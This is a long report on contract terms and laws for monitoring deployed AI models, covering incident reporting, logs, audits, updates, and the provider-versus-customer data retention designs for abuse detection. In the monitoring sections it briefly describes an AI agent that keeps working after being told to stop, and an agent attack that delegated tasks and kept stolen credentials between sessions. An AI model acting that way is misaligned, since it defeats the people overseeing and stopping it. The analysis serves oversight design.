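The authority's measures can include product recalls, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The authority must also notify the Commission and, because this incident concerns fundamental rights, the public bodies that protect those rights.

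The reporting route changes if one company has two roles. A bank that built the loan software itself would be both provider and deployer, and would report to the authority directly. Article 73(9) would probably limit its reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because it already reports other incidents under financial law. If a model provider sold recruitment software built on its own model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

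### Watching for problems before they become incidents

The Act also requires the software firm to keep checking its product after the sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the firm must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the software's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Spanish regulator's guide to this duty recommends performance indicators, automatic alerts and regular accuracy tests, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. The Commission must publish its own guidance by September 2, 2027, three months before the main rules begin to apply to credit scoring.

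The bank has much of the most useful data, such as who complained, who got a loan elsewhere and who repaid. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither article specifies what the bank must send or how often. A provider that wants monthly figures on rejected applicants has to ask for them in the contract.

Some failures may also go unreported because they involve several companies. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that a single system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms at German fuel stations, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement. A fraud split across forty businesses would pose a similar problem, because each business might correctly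 conclude that nothing serious happened on its own account. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but may not cover future ones.

### DORA and the bank's technology contracts

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the clearest case of a law dictating the contents of long-term technology contracts. It has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 17, 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*. It covers the digital services these firms buy, whether or not the services use AI, so it should apply to both the customer-service agent and the loan software.

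Under Article 30(2), every such contract must require the supplier to help the bank with incidents involving the supplier's service, either free or at a price set in advance. The supplier must also cooperate with the bank's supervisors.

Article 30(3) demands more if the service supports a critical or important function. An agent that only answers questions about fees probably doesn't, but one that is the main way for account holders to freeze lost cards might. The contract must then include:

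- precise performance targets, in numbers as well as words
- a duty to tell the bank about anything that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet them
- unrestricted rights for the bank and its supervisors to inspect and audit the supplier
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere.

The audit right addresses the main weakness of an informal promise to monitor, which is that the bank is unlikely to discover a lapse. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, for example by exposing their data, the parties may agree on another form of assurance.

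DORA also makes it easier for the bank to end the contract. Under Article 28(7), the bank must be able to do so after a significant breach, if its monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance, or if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages its technology risks. In the last two cases, the bank need not prove that the supplier broke the contract. However, this right is much less useful if the bank must still pay its minimum commitment, which the article does not settle.

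These rules work mainly by binding the bank. Anthropic's main terms give the bank no audit right, so it would have to negotiate one before using Claude for a critical function. Even a small bank may still be able to get one, because financial firms across the EU need much the same terms, and a provider that refused them would risk losing that whole market. The provider can also write one set of terms for all of them, which costs far less than negotiating with each. A shop that buys the same model has no such law to help it obtain these terms.

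DORA is meant to keep financial services running and their data secure. After a major technology incident, such as a long outage, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If an employee uses the model to write letters that defraud pensioners at other banks, this would probably not count as such an incident, since the bank's systems worked as intended.

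### Incident reports in the United States

The main state laws on advanced AI also focus on reports to the government. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

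California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Biased loan scores and mistaken refunds would not qualify. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a bank that discovered one would not have to rely on its provider to report it.

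AI companies promised outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026. An auditor can check things that a customer cannot, but a bank that wants to see the findings should ask for them in its contract.

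## Negotiated clauses for monitoring, incident notice and updates

A bank that wants more safety work than the standard terms promise has to negotiate for it, and lawyers have published plenty of suggested wording. *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, drafted by members of the Society for Computers & Law, a British technology law association, contains sample clauses for contracts between two businesses under English law. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides templates for public bodies. Law firms have also published checklists, mostly for customers.

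This material shows lawyers' advice rather than signed contracts. The Society's samples are illustrative and reflect the law of October 2024. Inside Privacy notes that the Commission's clauses are non-binding, and according to their disclaimer they are not an official position. An opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nevertheless describes them as fast becoming a reliable standard for private contracts. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells warned that the earlier 2023 version would carry the AI Act's shortcomings into every contract that used it.

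*Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for audit rights and for liability tied to results. Vendors resist some of this but are slowly conceding more, at least where AI is used for critical work. A large bank might therefore get many of the clauses below, while a shop would probably get very few.

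### Logs and who holds them

Investigating an incident requires a record of it. Under the European Commission's clauses, the supplier keeps the automatically generated logs that it controls throughout the contract and hands them to the buyer at the end. An optional clause gives the buyer real-time access.

Three years of the bank's logs would hold about 55 million conversations. They would be useful evidence but also a target for thieves, and the provider would have to pay to store and guard them. It makes more sense to split the record. The bank keeps the conversations, which it must protect anyway. The provider keeps the model version, time and filter results for each request, and the text of only the conversations it has flagged. Both sides need to use the same request numbers so that the bank can match what its agent wrote to the model version that wrote it.

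Some advice on confidentiality would make monitoring harder. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends treating data about a customer's usage as confidential, because even the timing and frequency of requests can reveal its plans. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) adds a promise by the vendor not to mix the customer's prompts with other customers' data. Read literally, that promise could stop a provider from comparing the traffic of forty businesses to find a fraud split among them. The bank could allow such comparisons only to detect abuse and still forbid training on its data.

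### Defining an incident and giving notice

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident would miss most of what can go wrong with a customer-service agent. The Society for Computers & Law starts from that definition but widens it to include incidents that a party reasonably suspects, and leaves space for a list specific to the customer's use. The bank's list might include showing one customer's data to another, paying refunds above the limit, and any hour when the provider's misuse filter was down.

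Each side would like a broad definition of an incident for the other's reports and a narrow one for its own. Near misses go unreported if the definition is too narrow, but one that is too broad produces so many reports that nobody reads them. If every mistake counted as an incident and the agent made one in 0.1% of its 50,000 daily conversations, the bank would have to send 50 reports a day. Severity tiers, which Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* mentions, reduce the problem. For example, one leaked account would require an urgent call, while wrong answers about fees would go into a monthly count.

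In the Society's sample, either party must notify the other "as soon as possible" after finding that the AI caused, or probably caused, a serious incident. The provider must also promptly give the customer copies of any reports it sends to the authorities about high-risk systems, if they concern the customer's use. A bank could also ask for prompt copies of reports about the underlying model, which the provider might otherwise send only to the AI Office.

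The weak point is waiting for a probable cause, which can take days to identify. A stricter clause would start the notice period when either side's staff first suspect an incident, and would allow the first message to be incomplete. The bank may have to send its supervisor a first report within 24 hours, so it needs the provider's initial answers before then. *When Vendors Add AI* (2026), by the law firm Torkin Manes, suggests notice within five business days of a regulatory action or court ruling that may restrict the customer's use, which is reasonable for legal news but far too slow for a data leak.

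To make the bank more willing to report, the contract should also bar the provider from penalising it merely for doing so. It should let the bank share the facts of an incident with other customers.

One of the Society's optional clauses requires each company to go through the contract's dispute procedure before filing a complaint about the AI with the authorities. This gives the other company a chance to fix the problem, but it could also keep a regulator uninformed for weeks while people outside the contract are still being harmed. An exception for continuing harm would remove most of that risk.

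### Joint investigations

The Society's sample requires both companies to cooperate in investigating serious incidents and correcting the causes. By itself, this duty is easy to satisfy with a few superficial meetings. The companies will tend to disagree about the cause, with the provider suspecting the bank's instructions and the bank suspecting the model.

A more useful clause would name the investigators and give them 30 days to produce one report on the root cause. Both companies would have to preserve their logs, and the provider would have to keep the faulty version available for testing. The report would list every change either side made in the month before the incident and record any disagreement.

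Both sides have reason to fear such a report, because victims could use it in court. The companies can agree not to use its conclusions against each other, while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence. That agreement cannot bind the victims, and the companies should not try to keep the report from regulators. They are more likely to fail by settling on a harmless phrase such as "unexpected model behaviour". Requiring the report to name at least one change that would have prevented the incident makes such vagueness harder.

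### Notice, testing and rollback of updates

Torkin Manes recommends 60 days' written notice of material changes and the customer's consent before the vendor replaces the underlying model. Notice gives the customer time to test the change. A right of consent is harder for a provider to grant, because a thousand customers with vetoes could force it to run old models indefinitely. If the veto covered security fixes, customers could also block patches for known vulnerabilities.

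The parties could instead agree that the bank chooses when to move to a new version within a fixed period, say 90 days. The provider could still apply an urgent safety fix immediately, but would have to explain the change within a day.

The word "material" is another weakness, because the provider usually decides what it covers. The European Commission's clauses use a similar concept, "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its first assessment. A bank could avoid disputes over the word by asking for a running list of all changes to the model, its filters and its hidden instructions, and for full notice of any change that moves the results of an agreed set of tests by more than an agreed amount.

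Morgan Lewis describes testing a new version in shadow mode, where it runs alongside the old one without affecting live decisions. If the bank shadowed a full day's 50,000 conversations and found no failures of a particular kind, it could be fairly confident that their rate was below about 0.006%. But the account holders are replying to the old version, so the bank cannot see how a conversation would have developed if the new version had asked a different question. For that reason, the bank also needs a live trial on a small share of its traffic.

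If the new version fails, the bank will want to return to the old one. National Law Review lists such a rollback among the remedies a contract should provide. Rollback works only if the provider is still running the old version, which ties up computing capacity. If the bank has rewritten its instructions for the new model, it must also restore the earlier ones.

Morgan Lewis also describes a "kill-switch" right, which lets the customer suspend the agent at once even if the vendor disagrees. The bank can usually do this anyway, because it controls the software around the model. The right is worth more if it also reduces the bank's minimum spending while a fault on the provider's side keeps the agent off. Otherwise the bank must still pay the full minimum after suspending the agent as a precaution.

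### Audits and a standing committee

The European Commission's clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a calendar year and in relation to any substantial modification. The auditor may interview staff and visit the supplier's premises, and the buyer may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor and reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit reveals a breach. This discourages audits when the buyer has little reason to suspect a breach.

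A provider with 1,000 such customers would face almost three audits a day, and each could expose other customers' data. Sharing the results of a single independent audit with all the customers would be cheaper for everyone. It would also help with the problem in the earlier models that no bank would pay alone for an audit that benefits fourteen banks.

The scope of an audit matters as much as its frequency. National Law Review recommends audits of security and data processing, and Torkin Manes of data practices. A provider could pass both and still be bad at catching fraud. With permission agreed in advance, an auditor could send 200 fraudulent requests from test accounts, on dates the provider does not know, and record how many the provider catches and how quickly. This test would almost certainly expose a provider that had quietly stopped monitoring. In the earlier example, a chance of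 about 3.3% that the bank would discover a lapse was enough for the provider to keep its promise.

Between audits, somebody has to deal with matters that the contract did not foresee. National Law Review advises naming people responsible for the relationship, holding regular reviews and repeating the risk assessment at least once a year. A standing committee could do this, but such committees easily turn into sales meetings, especially once the people who negotiated the contract have moved on. Giving the committee a real power, such as delaying a non-urgent update by two weeks, would help. The bank's internal auditors should also receive the minutes, because two companies that meet every month could agree to keep a problem quiet.

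### When the law or the technology changes

The Society for Computers & Law's sample covers changes in the law that affect how regulators classify the AI. The party that first notices such a change tells the other, they discuss its effects, and the text leaves a blank for them to fill in who pays. Morgan Lewis says vendors may prefer to divide such duties by who controls the relevant process.

A bank also needs a clause that allows renegotiation when the agent's capabilities change. It might apply when the provider releases a model that can work unsupervised for much longer, or when the bank raises the agent's refund limit or gives it a new tool. The provider will worry that the bank would use every release to renegotiate the price, so the clause should cover only safety duties and their cost.

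Renegotiation can also end in deadlock, so the contract needs a default. For example, the new capability could stay off until the parties agree, and either party could leave without a fee after 60 days.

### Exit and liability

The Society for Computers & Law's sample lets a customer suspend its own obligations after a material breach of listed clauses, and end the contract if the provider does not fix the problem within 30 days. These remedies help little against poor monitoring, because it is hard to prove.

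Torkin Manes lists events that let the customer end the contract without arguing over whether a material breach occurred. These include the vendor replacing the model or starting to train on the customer's data. The customer then gets back unused prepaid fees, owes nothing more on its minimum commitment and receives transition help, for example for 90 days. The vendor may first get 30 days to offer an equivalent model at no extra cost.

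A provider that has reserved computing capacity for the bank will fear that the bank could use a trivial event to cancel a contract whose price it no longer likes. Allowing cancellation only for serious, easily checked events, and setting a deadline for it, would address much of that concern. Torkin Manes' list also includes discontinuing a model, which is a harder problem. If withdrawing a dangerous model lets many customers cancel their commitments, the provider has a reason to keep the model in service. The list should therefore exempt withdrawals for safety if the provider offers a suitable replacement.

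The right to leave is also of little use to a bank with no other supplier ready. Morgan Lewis observes that transition terms often get too little attention until a customer wants to change vendors. A bank could run its agent on another provider's model for one day a year to test whether it can switch.

For liability, National Law Review suggests "supercaps", which multiply the general limit for particular harms such as data breaches or injury to third parties. If the bank pays $2 million a year, a supercap of three times that amount would be $6 million. A bad update can affect every customer at once, so a provider with 1,000 such customers could owe $6 billion. The provider might accept higher limits only for failures within its control, such as concealing an incident or changing the model without notice.

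A higher cap also has no effect unless the provider is liable. If the contract still supplies the model "as is", the bank may be unable to bring a claim, even with a $6 million cap.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

Most of these clauses give the customer more control over the provider. However, a 2026 agreement between OpenAI and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) reportedly leaves OpenAI in control of the safeguards, even though the Pentagon is far more powerful.

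OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract passages that let the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not intentionally for domestic surveillance of US persons. The Department also may not use it to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says it also runs the model only in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and other controls around the model. It says it can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses, check for itself whether the Department is respecting the limits, and end the contract over a violation. Its security-cleared engineers work with the Department.

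Control of the safeguards is the most important of these terms for monitoring. It appears in OpenAI's description of the contract but not in the passages OpenAI quotes. An amendment that The Intercept (2026) obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released about Google's and xAI's agreements have no such section.

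Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the safety stack is perhaps the most meaningful protection, because it can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while ending the contract comes too late to do so. But she also asks which term prevails if the safeguards block a lawful use, and the published passages of the contract do not settle this.

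Other critics doubt the limits themselves. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring may not cover monitoring that has any constraint at all, and questions whether OpenAI would resist pressure to remove a safeguard. A legal expert quoted by Fortune (2026) saw nothing in the released text to stop the Department from changing the policies the contract cites. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. Outsiders would need the full text of the contract to judge.

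The documents also show a customer asking for weaker safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of the contract included a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

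A bank will have milder versions of the same conflict, for example when a fraud filter blocks legitimate letters to customers. The bank and its provider can settle Tillipman's question in advance in their contract. They could agree that the block stays in place until named staff from both companies have reviewed it, and that the review must be finished within four hours.

### A three-year schedule for the bank

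The schedule below assumes the bank buys directly from the provider for $2 million a year. The 60 days' notice and the 90-day transition follow Torkin Manes, and the yearly audit follows the Commission's clauses. Most other figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Keeps versions, times, filter results and alerts for the whole term | Keeps conversations for 12 months under the same request numbers |
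| Abuse checks | Compares traffic across customers only to detect abuse | Permits this, but no training on its data |
| Urgent incidents | Gives notice within 12 hours of suspicion, answers the bank's first questions within 12 hours, warns other exposed customers within 72 | Gives notice within 12 hours of suspicion |
| Lesser faults | Sends monthly figures | Sends monthly figures |
| After a report | Does not penalise the bank for reporting | Keeps the dangerous function off |
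| Investigation | Preserves the faulty version | Preserves its instructions and tool settings |
| Updates | Gives 60 days' notice, keeps the old version for 90 days after the bank's trial begins, explains urgent fixes within a day | Tests in shadow mode, then on 5% of conversations for a week |
| Audit | Admits an independent auditor every year | Pays, but does not reimburse the provider if the audit finds a breach |
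| Committee | Sends a safety engineer every month | Sends the agent's manager every month |
| New law or capability | Negotiates for up to 60 days | Leaves the new capability off meanwhile |
| Early exit | Releases the bank from its commitment after a missed urgent notice, a hidden update or a refused audit | Uses this right within 60 days |
| Liability limit | $2 million, or $6 million for hidden incidents and unannounced updates | $2 million |

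The provider holds its prices for three years, but the bank may leave after each year with 60 days' notice. This avoids most of the harm that a long lock-in does to the provider's incentives. If the provider spent $300,000 on special filters, the bank would pay $200,000 to leave after the first year or $100,000 to leave after the second.

The first three months are a pilot in which the agent answers only questions about fees. If the pilot goes well, the agent then also handles account lookups and refunds. The auditor reports in month 9 of each year, a month before the bank must decide whether to leave. When the contract ends, the provider keeps monitoring through the 90-day transition until the last request.

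If the bank bought Claude through Bedrock, AWS would have to accept the duties that depend on seeing prompts. The integrator would need matching terms too. The Society for Computers & Law warns that an integrator is unlikely to promise more than the AI provider has promised it, so the bank should settle the provider's terms first.

### An update that reveals account details

In month 14, the provider announces a new version that better handles questions about shared finances. The bank shadows it for a day and finds nothing wrong, then moves 5% of its conversations to it.

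In one conversation in 2,000, an account holder mentions a spouse and the new version asks whether the question concerns both of them, then opens the spouse's separate account and lists recent payments. The shadow test missed this fault because the old version never asked that question, so no account holder ever answered it.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2,500 conversations a day move to the new version |
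| Day 4 ends | About five account holders have seen a spouse's payments |
| Day 5, 10:00 | A woman complains that the agent told her husband about a payment to a lawyer |
| 10:40 | The bank finds the conversation and returns all traffic to the old version |
| 11:00 | The bank notifies the provider |
| By 23:00 | The provider answers the bank's first questions and confirms that it has preserved the new version |
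| Day 8 | The provider has warned other customers whose agents can look up accounts |
| Day 35 | The companies finish their joint report |

If the bank had moved all its traffic on the first day, 25 people a day would have seen a spouse's payments, for a total of about 100 by the end of day 4. The provider's quick answers also help the bank report to the authorities on time.

The bank was partly lucky that the woman complained. The husband had no reason to, and most people in her position would never learn of the leak. Without her complaint, the trial week would probably have ended with about nine leaks and a decision to move everyone to the new version. The bank had the evidence in its logs from the first day, but the schedule did not require anyone to look. A simple automatic check would have caught the first case by flagging lookups of accounts that did not belong to the person logged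 in.

The joint report attributes the leaks to the update, which made the model more likely to open related accounts, and to the bank's lookup tool, which let it open any account. Restricting the tool to the logged-in person's accounts would have prevented every leak, whatever the model did. When the report is finished, the bank still has almost two months to make that change before the old model version becomes unavailable.

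The bank probably bears most of the cost. The provider gave notice, kept the old version running and answered on time, so it broke none of its promises and the $6 million limit does not apply. If the provider had changed the model without notice, the bank could have claimed its losses and ended the contract early.

The schedule would have worked less well if the new version had been an urgent security fix. The provider would have applied it to all traffic immediately, without a trial, and returning to the old version would have reopened the security hole. The bank's best option would have been to switch off account lookups and let the agent keep answering questions about fees.

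Other businesses depend on the provider's warning on day 8, but they cannot enforce a promise made to this bank. The bank has little reason to enforce it for them, since its own agent is already safe. The bank could at least require a copy of each warning, which would make it harder for the provider to skip one unnoticed.

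## Monitoring business traffic in practice: the data retention change of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and its largest customers renegotiated who may keep a customer's conversations and search them for abuse, one of the most sensitive terms in such contracts. Most regulated buyers wanted zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

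Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that label traffic as harmful or harmless. It may also keep the text of conversations its systems flag for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

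### From the June rule to the November beta

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models substantially more capable than earlier generations and riskier if misused. Only approved partners can use Mythos, while Fable is generally available with extra safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers of either model had to accept that their prompts and the model's answers would be stored for 30 days on every platform, but they could keep zero data retention for older Claude models.

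The data sharing that AWS required for Fable 5 was especially awkward for teams that had chosen Bedrock because their data never left it. Anthropic signalled that this would be normal for such models, InfoQ (2026) reported. (Three days after the launch, Anthropic had AWS cut off both models for a separate reason, a US export control directive.)

Customers complained on social media, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic exempted its latest Opus model from the rule, but the complaints continued, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In an August risk report, Anthropic admitted that the rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires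 data logs*.

OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar plan on CNBC, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

On September 1, Anthropic announced the plan as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention until the new system was ready. The public beta opened on November 23, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Covered models still require 30 days of records, but eligible customers can now keep them in their own cloud storage. The June rule remains the default for everyone else.

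### What several requests reveal together

According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters roughly this example. Someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software may be trying to repair it, and someone who asks about remote access or what security tools can detect may be an administrator. If the same person asks all these questions in separate conversations, they may be preparing an attack.

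Suppose a provider has 10,000 honest accounts, and on any day 1% of them ask each of these three questions. An alarm set to detect just one of the questions would flag about 100 honest accounts a day. If the questions were unrelated, only one honest account in a million would ask all three on the same day, so the combination would be much stronger evidence than any single question.

In reality the questions are related, because a company's security team may ask all three every week. If 50 of the accounts belong to such teams, the better alarm still produces up to 50 false alerts a day. Software can find accounts that ask all three questions, but a person who knows the account may have to judge what the combination means.

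Other kinds of misuse leave similar traces. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. An AI agent may keep working after someone tells it to stop, and its later actions look wrong only to a reader who has seen the instruction. In September, Anthropic described an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

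Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the software needs some record of earlier requests to compare them with later ones. A provider that promises to keep nothing can therefore do this kind of monitoring only if somebody else keeps the record. It is less clear how far back the record must go. Anthropic has argued for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security notes that the company has not shown why this should be 30 days.

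### Records held by the provider

Under the June rule, a bank that buys directly from Anthropic switches on 30-day retention. It can do this for a single workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep zero data retention in the others. Anthropic then stores the prompts and answers from that workspace and uses software to search them for patterns of misuse.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the conversations. If the software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive a log of who has accessed their data.

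This design sends the alert to people who have probably seen similar attacks on other companies. They can suspend an account themselves and search other customers' traffic for the same pattern. But they know little about the bank's business, and the bank has to let outsiders read conversations that it may have promised to keep confidential.

On Bedrock, where AWS does this work, the bank must explicitly allow human review before it can use Fable. AWS explains that the bank can also block this setting across its organisation, which makes Fable unavailable to all its teams. If AWS suspects a violation, it says it may email questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer that does not answer. A bank that does not check that mailbox could therefore lose its customer-service agent.

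### Records held by the customer

EFS leaves the records with the customer and brings the monitoring software to them. For a bank that buys directly from Anthropic, it works roughly as follows:

1. The bank sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
2. As the bank uses Claude, the system writes encrypted records to this storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).
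3. The bank keeps the records for 30 days.
4. Anthropic's software occasionally scans them for 15 minutes, looking for signs of sophisticated attacks.
5. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. The bank can feed these cases into its existing security software. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.
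6. The bank's security team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's own staff cannot read the stored records directly, which may make the review difficult. This restriction probably helps stop employees from browsing their colleagues' conversations, but it also means a bank should keep its own readable log. Without one, its reviewers might have little more than the case summary.

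Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges to store, read and write the data. At 50,000 conversations a day and 20 kilobytes each, 30 days of records would take about 30 gigabytes, which is very little for a bank. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most capable models, told Metz that he expects the fees to be "immaterial" next to the customer's other cloud costs.

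The reviewers will cost more. If an alert arrives at 11 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, a thief could use a stolen key for another 58 hours. Anthropic has its own alert but cannot tell whether the activity is a theft or an authorised security test. The contract could let Anthropic block that key if the bank has not answered within, say, four hours, while the bank's other keys keep working.

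EFS also does not cover everything a customer can do with Claude. It applies to ordinary requests, but files that the bank uploads through a separate service remain under that service's retention rules. Anthropic's batch service and hosted agents don't run under EFS. If the bank uses its own encryption key, it loses "structured outputs" on covered models. This feature makes the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read, and a refund agent may well depend on it. Customers of Microsoft Foundry are still waiting for EFS, and the beta may change.

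Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* slightly overstates the privacy of EFS by promising "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention. With zero data retention, there is normally no record to steal, while EFS creates a 30-day archive that the bank must protect. On its retention page, Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention, and lists no exception for EFS. This is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance, reported by Help Net Security, that it keeps no copies once the data is in the customer's storage. A bank should ask Anthropic to state in writing whether it can keep flagged conversations under EFS.

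The separate archives may also make it harder to compare traffic across customers. Each archive has its own owner and keys, and Anthropic has not made clear whether its software can search several together. Anthropic could still notice similar alerts from several customers and warn the others.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has described a similar design in much less detail. The bank's conversations stay on infrastructure that the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, software analyses related requests together and can raise an alert.

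The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. Without seeing any text, OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own logs and share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. Under EFS, by contrast, the customer reports back to Anthropic after its review.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but there was no public sign of either by early December. In late November, Metz reported that OpenAI was testing a more ambitious method called private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them. Anthropic has published more, including technical documentation for EFS and a white paper on the security of the data it holds under the June rule.

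*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, gives some idea of how the company might build such a system. It discusses confidential computing, in which hardware hides data from the people who run the machine, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software the machine is running. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a problem because a bank that has verified the scanning software would have to verify it again after every change.

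The table compares the three designs for customers that buy directly from the provider.

| | Anthropic's June rule | EFS | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic | Customer | Customer, or OpenAI under a planned option |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, or an eligible customer that asks to | Customer | Customer |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | Customer, and Anthropic without the text | Customer, and OpenAI without the text |
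| Who reads flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Who can cut off access | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

On Bedrock, AWS replaces Anthropic throughout the June column. AWS also runs the EFS software there, so the data stays with AWS and the customer.

### Why the parties disagreed

Anthropic justified the June rule by arguing that its new models could do much more damage in the wrong hands, and that filters which check one request at a time miss the most sophisticated attacks. It had seen attempts at fraud and cyberattacks, some using credentials stolen from business customers. The company also expected to lose business over the rule, which suggests that its concern was sincere. But neither its June policy page nor its September announcement gives the number of attacks that single-request filters missed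 and 30 days of records revealed. Without that number, customers could not judge how much safety they were getting in return for their data.

The customers generally accepted the need for monitoring. Many already watch their own employees for signs of misconduct and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. They objected mainly to having Anthropic keep and read the data. A company that lets a new party hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts. Strict rules may also govern who can see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. The companies' own reviewers are already trained and permitted to read such material.

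This is a strong argument for letting the customer's staff read the flagged text, but a weaker one for keeping all of it from the provider. A bank could remove the names and account numbers from a suspicious conversation and still show the provider how the attack worked.

OpenAI argued that customers need to be able to predict how a provider will treat their data, and that compulsory retention conflicts with their promises to others. It also had a commercial reason to object. It was competing with Anthropic for business customers and preparing for an expected stock market listing, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out. The same article notes that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms.

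OpenAI also consulted customers. Zach Powers, security chief at the health-care company Abridge, praised OpenAI for listening and acting on what it heard, in a statement published in Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026).

In August, Gogia described the disagreement as being about who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and the customer to keep the details of the case. By November, Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's position for customers who use EFS. Gogia thinks that this kind of monitoring is feasible but hard for customers to verify, and that zero data retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

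### How customers changed the rule

More than 100 companies helped Anthropic design EFS, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider globally systemically important. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked on the details for months. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had defined who holds the data and the keys, what the software may access and when a person may view the data. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe then tested the system privately.

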